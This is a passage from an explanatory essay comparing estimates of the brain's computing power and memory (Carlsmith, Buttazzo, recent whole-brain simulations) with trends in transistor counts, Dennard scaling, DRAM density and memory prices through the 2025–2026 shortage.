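No later study seems to have replaced Carlsmith's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) relies on his work and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which estimates civilisation's total computing in units of brains, uses 10¹⁶ and allows for a tenfold error in either direction. Neither figure is a new measurement, so they shouldn't count as independent support.

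### Whether one neuron is a whole network

Critics of the low figures say that a neuron does much more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites, the branches that receive most of the signals, can produce their own spikes, which change how the cell responds to signals on neighbouring branches. A neuron may therefore be more like a small multi-layer network than like a single unit in one. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues built a deep neural network that models a neuron's behaviour, and Carlsmith noted that using such a model for every neuron could require about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

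Spread over 10¹¹ neurons, 10²¹ FLOP/s is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each one, or 10,000 times the most Carlsmith allows. EfficientNet-B2 uses the same amount to classify ten photographs per second. So if each neuron needs that much, the brain uses as much computing on one cell as a computer uses to recognise everyday objects with something like human accuracy. The comparison isn't quite fair, because such networks fail on unusual images that people handle easily, and the visual cortex does a lot besides naming objects. But even if human-level vision takes a few powers of ten more computing than this, the whole visual cortex would need far less than the 10²¹ estimate implies.

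Imitating something can also take far more computation than doing its job. A neural network trained to copy a pocket calculator could easily use a million times more operations than the calculator does. Beniaguev's result shows that 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron may be enough for one kind of model, but it doesn't establish how much of the neuron's behaviour the brain uses. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal. The slower chemistry inside neurons, such as making new proteins, adds less to the total than its complexity suggests, because it produces few changes per second.

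### How much memory a brain needs

Buttazzo's memory figure assumed 10¹² neurons. The modern count is 86 billion, with about 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain. The most precise count covers only the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, and finds about 164 trillion synapses, give or take 17%. Buttazzo assumed too few synapses per neuron but nearly twelve times too many neurons, and the two errors largely cancel. His total of 1,000 trillion synapses is at the top of the modern range.

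His figure of 4 bytes (32 bits) per synapse also looks too high. Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the strength of a synapse holds about 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 levels. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives this as 4.7 levels, probably by mistake.) At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁵ synapses need about 600,000 gigabytes instead of 4 million.

The machine also has to store which neurons each synapse connects, in addition to the synapse's strength. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, far more than the strength itself takes.

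| What the machine stores for each synapse | Memory for 10¹⁴ synapses | Memory for 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in 4.7 bits | 60,000 GB | 600,000 GB |
| Strength in 1 byte | 100,000 GB | 1 million GB |
| Strength in 4 bytes (Buttazzo) | 400,000 GB | 4 million GB |
| Strength in 4.7 bits, plus a 37-bit address | 520,000 GB | 5.2 million GB |

The last entry is almost the same as Buttazzo's 5 million gigabytes, although he calculated his figure differently. Addresses could be shorter in practice, since many connections are local. Buttazzo's formula gives 2021 for the smallest figure in the table and 2029 for the largest, so modern biology moves his date by at most eight years, and possibly not at all.

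The one-byte row is the most common choice. Bostrom thought one byte per synapse was reasonable. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which simulates a fruit fly's brain on a brain-like chip, estimates that storing the synapse strengths of a human brain would take roughly a million gigabytes.

Bostrom concluded that processing speed would be harder to provide than memory. Computers have historically had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and he expected a synapse to need one byte but 100 operations per second. With a realistic firing rate of about one per second, that argument no longer holds. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude instead that memory and the speed of the links between processors are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains.

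### Simulations at the scale of a human brain

Researchers have now run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported the one with the most synapses, run on the LineShine supercomputer, in *CerebroSim* (September 2026). They also give figures for two earlier simulations.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors |
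| Mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computing nodes |
| CerebroSim on LineShine (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 computing nodes |

CerebroSim reached its size by using very simple parts. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total is high enough. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to set how likely different regions are to connect, then drew the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, so the model can't learn. Its spiking patterns differ between a normal and an epileptic setting, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans.

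Memory was still a serious obstacle. The whole-brain model needs at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, for a total of up to 2.65 million gigabytes. That is about half of Buttazzo's figure, for a tenth as many synapses. To save memory, the program doesn't store the synapses but generates them again from the same random seed whenever a neuron fires. In a test on under 1% of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had to do something similar in an earlier simulation because he lacked the 10 million gigabytes needed to store every synapse. This method only works while the synapses stay fixed, so a simulated brain that learns would have to store what it had learned.

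The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1% of those nodes' peak. Much of the difficulty is moving data. Spikes travel between processors in messages averaging 357 bytes, but the network reaches full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Benchmark scores and chip specifications therefore greatly overstate how much of a brain a machine can simulate.

Feng and colleagues do not state how many seconds of brain activity the run covered, so 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cannot be treated as a measured figure for the brain, even though it falls among the estimates. If the run was 100 times slower than a living brain, running the same simple model in real time would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

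The computing a brain simulation needs depends heavily on its level of detail. The mouse simulation, whose neurons include far more of the cell's biology than CerebroSim's, ran at an estimated 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 800 million per neuron, compared with about 280,000 for CerebroSim. At the mouse simulation's rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, without correcting for the simulation running slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues list the question of which biological details a faithful copy needs as one of the field's central unsolved problems.

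### The figures side by side

Most authors prefer estimates of the brain's computing power between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Hardware growing 316-fold per decade would cross that range in twelve years. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them multiply the same synapse counts. Carlsmith's range for a single method is wider than the gap between most of the authors' estimates.

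| Author | Method | Brain figure (operations per second unless stated) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | Synapse count | 10¹⁶ | None given |
| Merkle | Energy of nerve impulses | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ | About tenfold either way |
| Merkle | Retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 100-fold |
| Kurzweil | Synapse count | 2 × 10¹⁶, later 10¹⁶ | None given |
| Moravec | Retina | 10¹⁴ | None given |
| Bostrom | Synapse count | 10¹⁷ | Down to 10¹⁴, using Moravec's figure |
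| Hall | Synapse count, lowered by judgement | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ before the reduction |
| AI Impacts | Communication | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | 36-fold |
| Carlsmith | Modelling cells and synapses | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Visual cortex | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10,000-fold |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up | Neural network for each neuron | 10²¹ | None given |
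| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Earlier estimates | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ |
| Buttazzo | Memory for synapses | 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes | None given |

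## How many transistors fit on a chip

The number of components on a chip grew more than 300-fold between 1965 and 1975. Since then it has grown only 20- to 30-fold per decade on average, a little slower than the two-year doubling that most people now call Moore's law.

### Moore's two forecasts

Moore had very little data in 1965. His graph began with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a chip of about 60 components that Fairchild was about to introduce. That was about six doublings in six years, or one a year. He extended the line to 1975, which gave 65,000 components.

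Moore didn't think fitting 65,000 components on a chip would need much finer manufacturing. The methods of 1965 could already place 500 components along an inch of silicon, or 250,000 in a square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. Critics worried more about faults. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that only 10 to 20% of the transistors manufactured worked, and critics multiplied those odds together for every transistor in a circuit. If one transistor in five works, a circuit of eight works about once in 400,000 attempts. Moore expected better production methods to solve this, since he saw no fundamental obstacle to making every chip work.

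The most complex chip on the market in 1975 had about 32,000 components, according to Moore's *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). That was half what he had forecast ten years earlier, but 530 to 640 times the 50 or 60 components on a chip in 1965.

In 1975 Moore worked out where the growth since 1959 had come from. The largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area. Finer lines, down from 25 micrometres to 5, allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but doubling every year for 16 years gives about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to designers' "cleverness" in removing wasted space between components.

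The 1975 chip had little wasted space left to remove, because it was a memory built from charge-coupled devices (CCDs), whose components sit right next to each other. Without further cleverness, growth would depend on larger chips and finer lines, which had produced 640-fold growth in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. Moore rounded the contribution of cleverness to half of the doublings, so removing it lengthened the doubling time from one year to two.

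Moore expected the slowdown to take until about 1980, because Intel, the company he had co-founded, was developing larger CCD memories. Intel never sold them. CCDs were especially prone to losing data when hit by particles from the chips' packaging. Instead, growth slowed immediately. In 1995 Moore expected a memory chip with about 67 million transistors to go on sale that year or the next. Going from 32,000 components to 67 million by then means doubling every 22 or 23 months, or about 40-fold growth per decade.

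### Where the 18 months came from

Buttazzo wrote that Moore predicted in 1973 that transistor counts would double every 18 months. Moore's forecasts date from 1965 and 1975, and neither gives that rate. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American in *Gordon E. Moore* (1997). In an interview with Engineer Live, Moore said the figure probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about computing power. Computing power can double every 18 months while transistor counts double every two years if each transistor also gets faster.

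House's 18-month doubling time is wrongly quoted as Moore's, but transistor counts may have grown that fast for a time. In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, Moore says they doubled every 18 months "for a while" before slowing to a doubling every two years or nearly so.

Mollick (2006) argues in *Establishing Moore's Law* that the law seems so accurate because people kept revising it. Moore changed the rate, and the industry changed which chips it counted. The original forecast was for chips with the lowest cost per component. By the early 1980s, people were applying the law to memory chips, which had the most transistors because they repeat one simple cell many times.

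Moore's law also influenced the trend it was meant to predict. Moore says the industry noticed that it was introducing a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, and companies then moved to every two years to get ahead of their competitors. Bohr (2007) gives similar timing in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper*, with three-year generations in the 1970s and 1980s and two-year generations later. The trend therefore partly reflects what companies planned and paid for, so it is less safe to extrapolate than a law of nature.

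### How manufacturers shrink transistors

Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. *Trends in computer technology* (Dooijes, 1994) describes the steps. The manufacturer forms a layer of insulating silicon dioxide on a wafer, a thin slice of pure silicon, and adds a light-sensitive coating. A machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coating in ultraviolet light, and a solvent removes the coating where the light fell. The manufacturer then etches away the oxide underneath and implants atoms of another element in the exposed silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

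Repeating these steps with different patterns builds up the circuit. The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into chips and tests each one. When Dooijes was writing, more than half usually failed.

Narrower lines save space in both directions, so halving the width and spacing of the lines fits four times as many components in the same area. A typical chip generation reduced both to about 70% of their previous size, which doubles the density. With a new generation every three years, density grows about tenfold per decade, and the rest of the growth in transistors per chip has to come from larger chips. With a new generation every two years, density alone grows 32-fold per decade.

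Printing finer lines generally requires light of a shorter wavelength. In 2006 the most advanced machines used light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the industry was working on extreme ultraviolet light at about 13. No material is fully transparent to light of that wavelength, so the machines need mirrors instead of lenses, and the mirrors absorb much of it. Moore described one design with more than 30 reflections, each returning 60 to 70% of the light. Even at 70%, only about one part in 45,000 would remain after 30 reflections. Manufacturers eventually got the technology to work, with fewer mirrors, and began using it in mass production around 2019.

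### Dennard's rules

Smaller transistors would have been much less useful if they had also made chips hotter. A group at IBM worked out how to avoid this in the early 1970s and published the rules in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974).

A MOSFET is a transistor that works as a switch, controlled by a terminal called the gate. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon below. When the voltage on the gate rises above the threshold voltage, current flows through the silicon and the switch is on.

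Dennard's group reduced the transistor's voltages and all its dimensions, including the thickness of the insulator, by the same factor. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor the same, because the field depends on voltage divided by distance. They also increased the concentration of implanted atoms in the silicon. To test the idea, they built transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. The smaller transistors behaved like the larger ones, but at a fifth of the voltage and current.

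When a new generation shrinks dimensions to 70%, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Each switches about 1.4 times as fast, because it has less charge to move. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge stored per volt) times voltage squared. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its previous value and voltage squared to 0.5, so the energy falls to about 0.35. Multiplying 2 by 1.4 by 0.35 gives about 1, so the chip produces no more heat per unit area than before.

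Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually have melted.

The industry never followed the rules exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, found that processors ran at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s. This was possible because manufacturers had switched to CMOS, a circuit design that used about a tenth of the power. Voltage then fell roughly in line with transistor size, but designers roughly doubled clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, each generation instead of raising it 1.4-fold. Power per unit area rose 30-fold over the period the review covered.

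### Why the rules stopped working

A transistor below its threshold voltage still lets a little current through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Its growth rate depends on temperature because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier meant to stop them, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase leakage tenfold.

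Dennard and colleagues had noticed the problem in 1974. One solution was to lower the temperature by the same factor as the dimensions, but for their fivefold reduction the chip would have had to run at about 60 kelvin (−213°C), which would have upset other parts of the design. They concluded that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the leakage. While threshold voltages were high, the leakage was so small that it could grow many times over and still matter little.

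By the early 2000s, manufacturers couldn't lower the threshold voltage much further without wasting too much power in transistors that were switched off. They couldn't lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation.

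The following table shows the effect of one generation of shrinking to 70%. It includes only switching energy, so leakage would make the figures in the last two columns worse.

| Quantity, relative to the previous generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
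| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Heat per unit area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

With the voltage fixed and the clock getting faster, heat per unit area doubles every generation. Even at the same clock speed, it rises by 40% unless some transistors sit idle or designers find other ways to save power. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* says that by 2005 heat per unit area had reached the limit of what manufacturers could affordably package and cool.

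Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate. In the 90-nanometre generation, this insulator was only 1.2 nanometres thick, a couple of molecular layers, so electrons could pass through it by quantum tunnelling. Moore described a replacement material that could be 3 nanometres thick and still give the gate more control over the silicon. It cut this leakage more than a hundredfold. But it didn't reduce the current that flows below the threshold, so it couldn't restore Dennard's rules.

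Clock speeds levelled off around 2005 because chips had reached their heat limit. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

Several slower cores use less energy than one fast core because making a core faster takes much more energy when it is already running near its top speed. In calculations by Horowitz and colleagues for a simple 90-nanometre circuit, a small increase in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. Two cores at half speed can therefore do the same work as one at full speed with less power, if the work can be split between them. Extra cores are of little use for some programs because their work doesn't divide well.

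Designers also turned to specialised chips. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy fetching and interpreting instructions, and a chip built for one kind of calculation can skip much of that work. Horowitz and colleagues thought that rethinking a task in this way could save more power than any other method, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The accelerators that now run most AI combine both ideas.

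The end of Dennard scaling also affects forecasts such as Hall's, which count operations per second rather than transistors. With two-year generations, Dennard's rules would give 32 times as many transistors per decade in the same area, each 5.7 times as fast, or about 180 times as many switching events per second. If clock speed doubled every generation, the figure would be about 1,000. In the 1990s, 300-fold growth per decade in computing speed was therefore plausible, even though transistor counts were growing much more slowly. The extra growth ended when clock speeds stopped rising.

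### Transistor counts since 1971

The table lists leading processors about ten years apart. The first three transistor counts come from Dooijes, and the later ones come from the manufacturers. Where the interval isn't ten years, the last column converts the growth to a rate per decade. The 2026 count is for one of the two main pieces of silicon in Nvidia's Rubin graphics processor.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Growth since previous row | Growth per decade |
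|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | | |
| 1980 | Motorola 68000 | 68,000 | 30-fold | 43-fold |
| 1992 | DEC Alpha | 1.7 million | 25-fold | 15-fold |
| 2002 | Intel Itanium 2 | 221 million | 130-fold | 130-fold |
| 2012 | Nvidia GK110 | 7.1 billion | 32-fold | 32-fold |
| 2022 | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| 2026 | Nvidia Rubin, one piece | at most 168 billion | 2.1-fold | 6-fold |

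No row reaches even half of 300-fold. Two are above the 32-fold of Moore's law, one matches it and three are below. The individual rates depend heavily on which chips one picks. For example, the 130-fold increase to 2002 partly reflects Intel's decision to put a large amount of memory on the same chip as the processor. The rate over the whole period, from 1971 to 2026, is more reliable. It is about 27-fold per decade, or a doubling every 25 months.

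The two most recent rows suggest a real slowdown, since both compare large graphics processors from the same company. Gale, Wandel and Hill (2019), in *Will recent advances in AI result in a paradigm shift in Astrobiology and SETI?*, plotted processors up to 2017 and found they still fitted a two-year doubling. (They also credited that rate to Moore's 1965 paper, which has a one-year doubling.) A slowdown that began around 2017 would hardly show on their graph, which covers nearly fifty years.

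Transistor counts therefore grew 300-fold per decade only in the early period. If they grew steadily to 32,000 in 1975 and then doubled every 22 months, the last ten-year period of 300-fold growth ended in about 1977. Buttazzo measured his rate for PC memory from 1980 onwards, so it can't have come from transistor counts alone.

### Chips made of several pieces

Manufacturers now often join several pieces of silicon in one package and sell the result as a single chip, which lets the chip exceed the area a lithography machine can expose at once. That area is at most about 858 square millimetres, and the largest graphics processors already come close to it.

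The growth rate depends heavily on whether transistors are counted per package or per piece of silicon. Nvidia gives 336 billion transistors for Rubin, 4.2 times as many as the H100 had four years earlier. At that rate, the number per package would grow 36-fold per decade, slightly faster than Moore's law, while the number on each piece would grow about 6-fold. Both are correct measures of chip growth, but the package contains more transistors largely because it contains more silicon, and a buyer has to pay for the second piece.

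Cerebras, an American chipmaker, goes further and makes a single chip from almost a whole wafer. Its WSE-3, introduced in 2024, has 4 trillion transistors, 50 times as many as the H100, but it has about 57 times the area, so its transistors are no more tightly packed.

The WSE-3 has 560 times as many transistors as the GK110 of 2012, which came out twelve years earlier. That is still only about 200-fold per decade, and nobody could repeat the increase, because the WSE-3 already takes up a whole wafer and the next step up would need several.

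### Density and cost

Density used to double with each generation, but recent gains are much smaller. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, says its N2 process, which entered mass production in late 2025, is about 15% denser than the previous N3E. In April 2025 it announced a successor for 2028, called A14, that would be about 20% denser than N2. Together these gains would increase density 1.4-fold over roughly five years, or about 2-fold per decade. Intel claims its 18A process, which also entered production in 2025, is up to 30% denser than the earlier Intel 3.

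Names for chip generations, such as "2 nanometre", no longer match the size of any part of the transistor, and transistors have shrunk less than the names imply. Forecasts for the 2030s from the Belgian research centre imec and the IRDS, an international industry roadmap, include stacking transistors on top of one another. That would fit more transistors into the same area without making each one much smaller.

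The cost of a transistor depends on density and on the price of finished silicon. Moore said that silicon had sold for around a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. While that price held steady, doubling the density halved the cost of each transistor.

In 1995 Moore pointed out that a memory chip with over 4 million transistors cost less than a single transistor had in 1960. He estimated that the price per transistor had fallen about ten-million-fold over 35 years, or 100-fold per decade. This slightly overstates the fall, because the 1960 price included a package for just one transistor. By 2004 the average transistor across all kinds of chips cost about a ten-millionth of a dollar.

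Factory costs were rising at the same time. A typical machine for Intel's first factory cost $12,000 in 1968, and in 1995 Moore expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. He thought money might limit progress as much as physics did. But two years later he told Gibbs that billion-dollar factories had not been the barrier people expected.

People in the chip industry disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, argued at an industry conference in December 2023 that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from about 2011. Manufacturers generally say it is still falling, but they don't publish the prices their large customers pay. When density doubled with a new generation, transistors got cheaper as long as the price per wafer less than doubled. If density rises by only 15%, any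 increase in wafer price above 15% makes each transistor more expensive.

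## How memory has grown

PC memory has grown far more slowly than Buttazzo expected. His formula gives a typical PC 100 gigabytes in 2010, about 32,000 gigabytes in 2020 and a million gigabytes (one petabyte, or 10¹⁵ bytes) in 2026. Real PCs had about 3 gigabytes in 2010, and most now have 16 or 32.

The 2010 figure comes from IHS iSuppli, a market research firm that tracked the memory in new PCs. Evertiq's *Growth of DRAM content in notebook PCs decelerates* (2011) reports that the firm expected the average notebook to have 4.0 gigabytes in 2011, 25% more than the year before, so the 2010 average was about 3.2 gigabytes. The 2023 figure comes from Micron, one of three companies that make most of the world's memory chips. Its *Fiscal Q4 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) put the average across all PCs at around 12 gigabytes.

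The best guide to memory in 2020 is a monthly survey of computers used with Steam, an online games shop. The most common amount was 8 gigabytes in December 2017, according to Game Informer's *Steam Reveals The Most Popular PC Specs For December 2017* (2018). TechPowerUp reported that over 47% of users had at least 16 by December 2021, so a typical machine in 2020 had between 8 and 16. Notebookcheck reported in March 2026 that 41% of users had 16 gigabytes and 37% had 32. Gamers tend to buy better PCs than other people, so these figures probably understate the formula's error a little.

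Working backwards from the notebook figure of 3.2 gigabytes gives about 130 megabytes for 2001. Evertiq's *Growth of DRAM content in PCs slows* gives iSuppli's annual growth rates for memory in the average new PC: 40 to 45% in the early 2000s, 38% in 2009 and 25% in 2010. CIE Online's *Sign of shifting technology markets as DRAM growth in PCs slows* adds 56% for 2007 and 50% for 2008. The 2001 estimate is rough because it applies growth rates for all PCs to a figure for notebooks.

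| Year | Buttazzo's formula | Typical or average PC | Formula too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.56 GB | about 0.13 GB | 4 times |
| 2010 | 100 GB | 3.2 GB | 31 times |
| 2020 | 32,000 GB | 8 to 16 GB | 2,000 to 4,000 times |
| 2023 | 178,000 GB | 12 GB | 15,000 times |
| 2026 | 1 million GB | 16 to 32 GB | 31,000 to 62,000 times |

The formula's estimate was already about four times too high in the year Buttazzo published it. When he republished it in 2008, it gave 32 gigabytes, while the average new PC had about 1.9.

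The main problem with Buttazzo's line seems to be its slope. iSuppli found that memory per PC grew 48% a year from 1985 to 2009, or 50-fold per decade, while Buttazzo's line rises 316-fold per decade. Counting back from 2009 at 48% a year gives about 210 kilobytes for 1985, while his formula gives 56 kilobytes. His line therefore starts too low and ends too high. On iSuppli's figures, memory in the average PC never sustained the growth rate he projected, even before growth slowed.

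Between 2001 and 2023, memory per PC grew about 23% a year, or 8-fold per decade. If it keeps growing at that rate, a typical PC will reach Buttazzo's 5 million gigabytes in about 2086.

| Growth rate, starting from 12 GB in 2023 | Factor per decade | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Buttazzo's rate | 316 | 2045 |
| 1985 to 2009 | 50 | 2056 |
| 2001 to 2023 | 8 | 2086 |
| 2010 to 2023 | 3 | about 2150 |

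The last date is not much of a forecast, since nobody knows whether people will own PCs in 2150. The prediction still fails with a lower estimate of the brain's memory. If the brain holds 10¹⁴ bytes instead of 5 × 10¹⁵, memory growing at the 2001 to 2023 rate would match it in 2067.

Memory growth slowed partly because buyers stopped needing more. Each new version of Windows used to require more memory, but Windows 7 needed no more than Windows Vista, and Microsoft signalled that Windows 8 wouldn't need more either. Notebook makers also wanted thin machines with long battery life, which left less room for memory chips. iSuppli noticed these trends but still overestimated growth. In 2011 it forecast 10.2 gigabytes for the average notebook in 2015, and the average PC had only slightly more than that eight years later.

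### How a memory cell works

Memory also became harder to shrink, so weak demand is only part of the explanation. A DRAM cell stores one bit using a transistor and a capacitor. To write a bit, the chip switches on the transistor and charges the capacitor for a 1 or drains it for a 0. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

To read a cell, the chip connects its capacitor to a long wire, the bit line, which serves hundreds of cells. The chip first sets the bit line to half the supply voltage. Charge then flows between the capacitor and the line, and an amplifier at the end of the line detects the small change in voltage:

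change in voltage = ½ × supply voltage × C / (C + L),

where C is the capacitance of the cell and L that of the bit line. Suppose the supply is 1.1 volts, C is 10 femtofarads (10⁻¹⁴ farads) and L is 40. The line's voltage then changes by 0.11 volts. Halving C reduces the change to 0.06 volts, which the amplifier could more easily confuse with electrical noise.

Capacitors are harder to shrink than transistors because a smaller capacitor may hold too little charge to read. The charge it holds at a given voltage is proportional to the area of its plates divided by the thickness of the insulator between them. Manufacturers have kept the plate area large by making the capacitor a narrow cylinder, dozens of times taller than it is wide. Taller cylinders are difficult to etch evenly and can lean into their neighbours. Thinner insulators leak more charge, so the remaining option is to find better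 insulating materials.

Chip capacity grew quickly while these problems were manageable. Intel's first DRAM chip, from 1970, held 1,024 bits. Capacity then quadrupled about every three years, which is 100-fold growth per decade, until the 64-megabit chips of the mid-1990s. The largest standard chips reached 32 gigabits around 2023. That increase was 512-fold in about 28 years, or 9-fold per decade.

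Manufacturers can also stack chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the main memory of most AI accelerators, consists of stacked DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. Micron's stack of twelve chips holds 36 gigabytes, compared with 24 in a competitor's stack of eight. The extra capacity comes entirely from 50% more chips, so it doesn't make a gigabyte cheaper the way smaller cells did.

Processors also have memory on the chip itself, called SRAM. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, which hold each other in one of two states while the power is on. SRAM is much faster than DRAM but takes up more space per bit. Its cells have no capacitor, but their transistors have to match closely, and tiny random differences between them matter more as the transistors shrink.

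SRAM's slowdown came later than DRAM's but was more abrupt. TSMC's smallest SRAM cell measured 0.027 square micrometres in its 7-nanometre generation and 0.021 in its 5-nanometre generation of 2020. It was still 0.021 in N3E, three years later, although TSMC had made other circuits denser. The wafer-sized WSE-3 from Cerebras has 44 gigabytes of SRAM alongside its processors. Storing Buttazzo's 5 million gigabytes in SRAM would take about 114,000 of these wafers.

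### What a gigabyte costs

The price of memory fell about as fast as chip capacity grew, and then its decline slowed too. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* adjusted two sets of prices for inflation, one collected by the retired computer scientist John McCallum and one from the market research firm Objective Analysis.

| Data | Years | Fall in price per year | Gigabytes per dollar, factor per decade |
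|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum | 1957–2018 | 36% | about 90 |
| Objective Analysis | 1991–2019 | 33% | about 50 |
| McCallum | 2010–2018 | 15% | 5 |
| Objective Analysis | 2010–2019 | 12% | 3.6 |

The two datasets agree well, but AI Impacts couldn't rule out that they share sources. Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues McCallum's series, uses the lowest retail price found, so an ordinary buyer may pay more.

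Manufacturing costs also suggest that the slowdown will last. Micron expected the cost of making DRAM, excluding HBM, to fall by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage in its 2025 financial year. At 7% a year, costs halve in about a decade, which is too slow to sustain a tenfold fall in memory prices every five years.

Since 2025, memory prices have risen enough to reverse most or all of their fall since 2010. In December 2010, computer makers paid $21 for a 2-gigabyte module, or $10.50 per gigabyte, according to Silicon Republic's *DRAM pricing collapse continued in December*. Six months earlier they had paid $22.20 per gigabyte. In October 2026, 128 gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard type for PCs, cost up to $3,399, or $26.60 per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*.

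Adjusted for inflation of roughly 50%, the two 2010 prices are about $16 and $33 in today's money, so the 2026 price lies between them. The comparison exaggerates the rise, because large companies buying in bulk in 2010 paid less than someone buying a top-end kit in a shop. Even if we correct for this by a factor of three, a gigabyte is only about two to four times cheaper than it was sixteen years earlier.

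### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

AI data centers caused most of the recent price rise. They need HBM for their accelerators and ordinary DRAM for the rest of each server. HBM requires up to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as DDR5, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Why DRAM prices keep rising in the age of AI*. Micron expected HBM to grow from 1.5% of all DRAM bits in 2023 to about 6% in 2025. At four times the wafers per gigabyte, that 6% would take about a fifth of the DRAM industry's wafers.

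Manufacturers had little spare capacity to meet this demand. They had cut investment when prices collapsed in 2023, so Micron expected the industry to process fewer DRAM wafers in 2024 than at its 2022 peak. In May 2025, buyers still had more bargaining power. When Nvidia opened talks that month about supplies for 2026, early HBM prices were lower than in 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

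That changed within months, as cloud companies ordered more AI servers than suppliers had expected and began stocking up on memory. DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks by early December, according to Contrary Research's *Is the memory shortage intentional*.

The market researcher TrendForce estimates the contract prices that large buyers negotiate with manufacturers. Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high* quotes TrendForce's forecast that PC makers would pay 90 to 95% more in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese news site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* gives rises of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM prices to rise 10 to 15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

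Multiplied together, these give a price about five and a half times higher after one year. The estimate is loose because it mixes forecasts with later estimates and the quarters don't all cover the same products. Retail prices also rose. German shops charged about six times as much for DDR5 in November 2026 as in July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Bad news, budget fans*.

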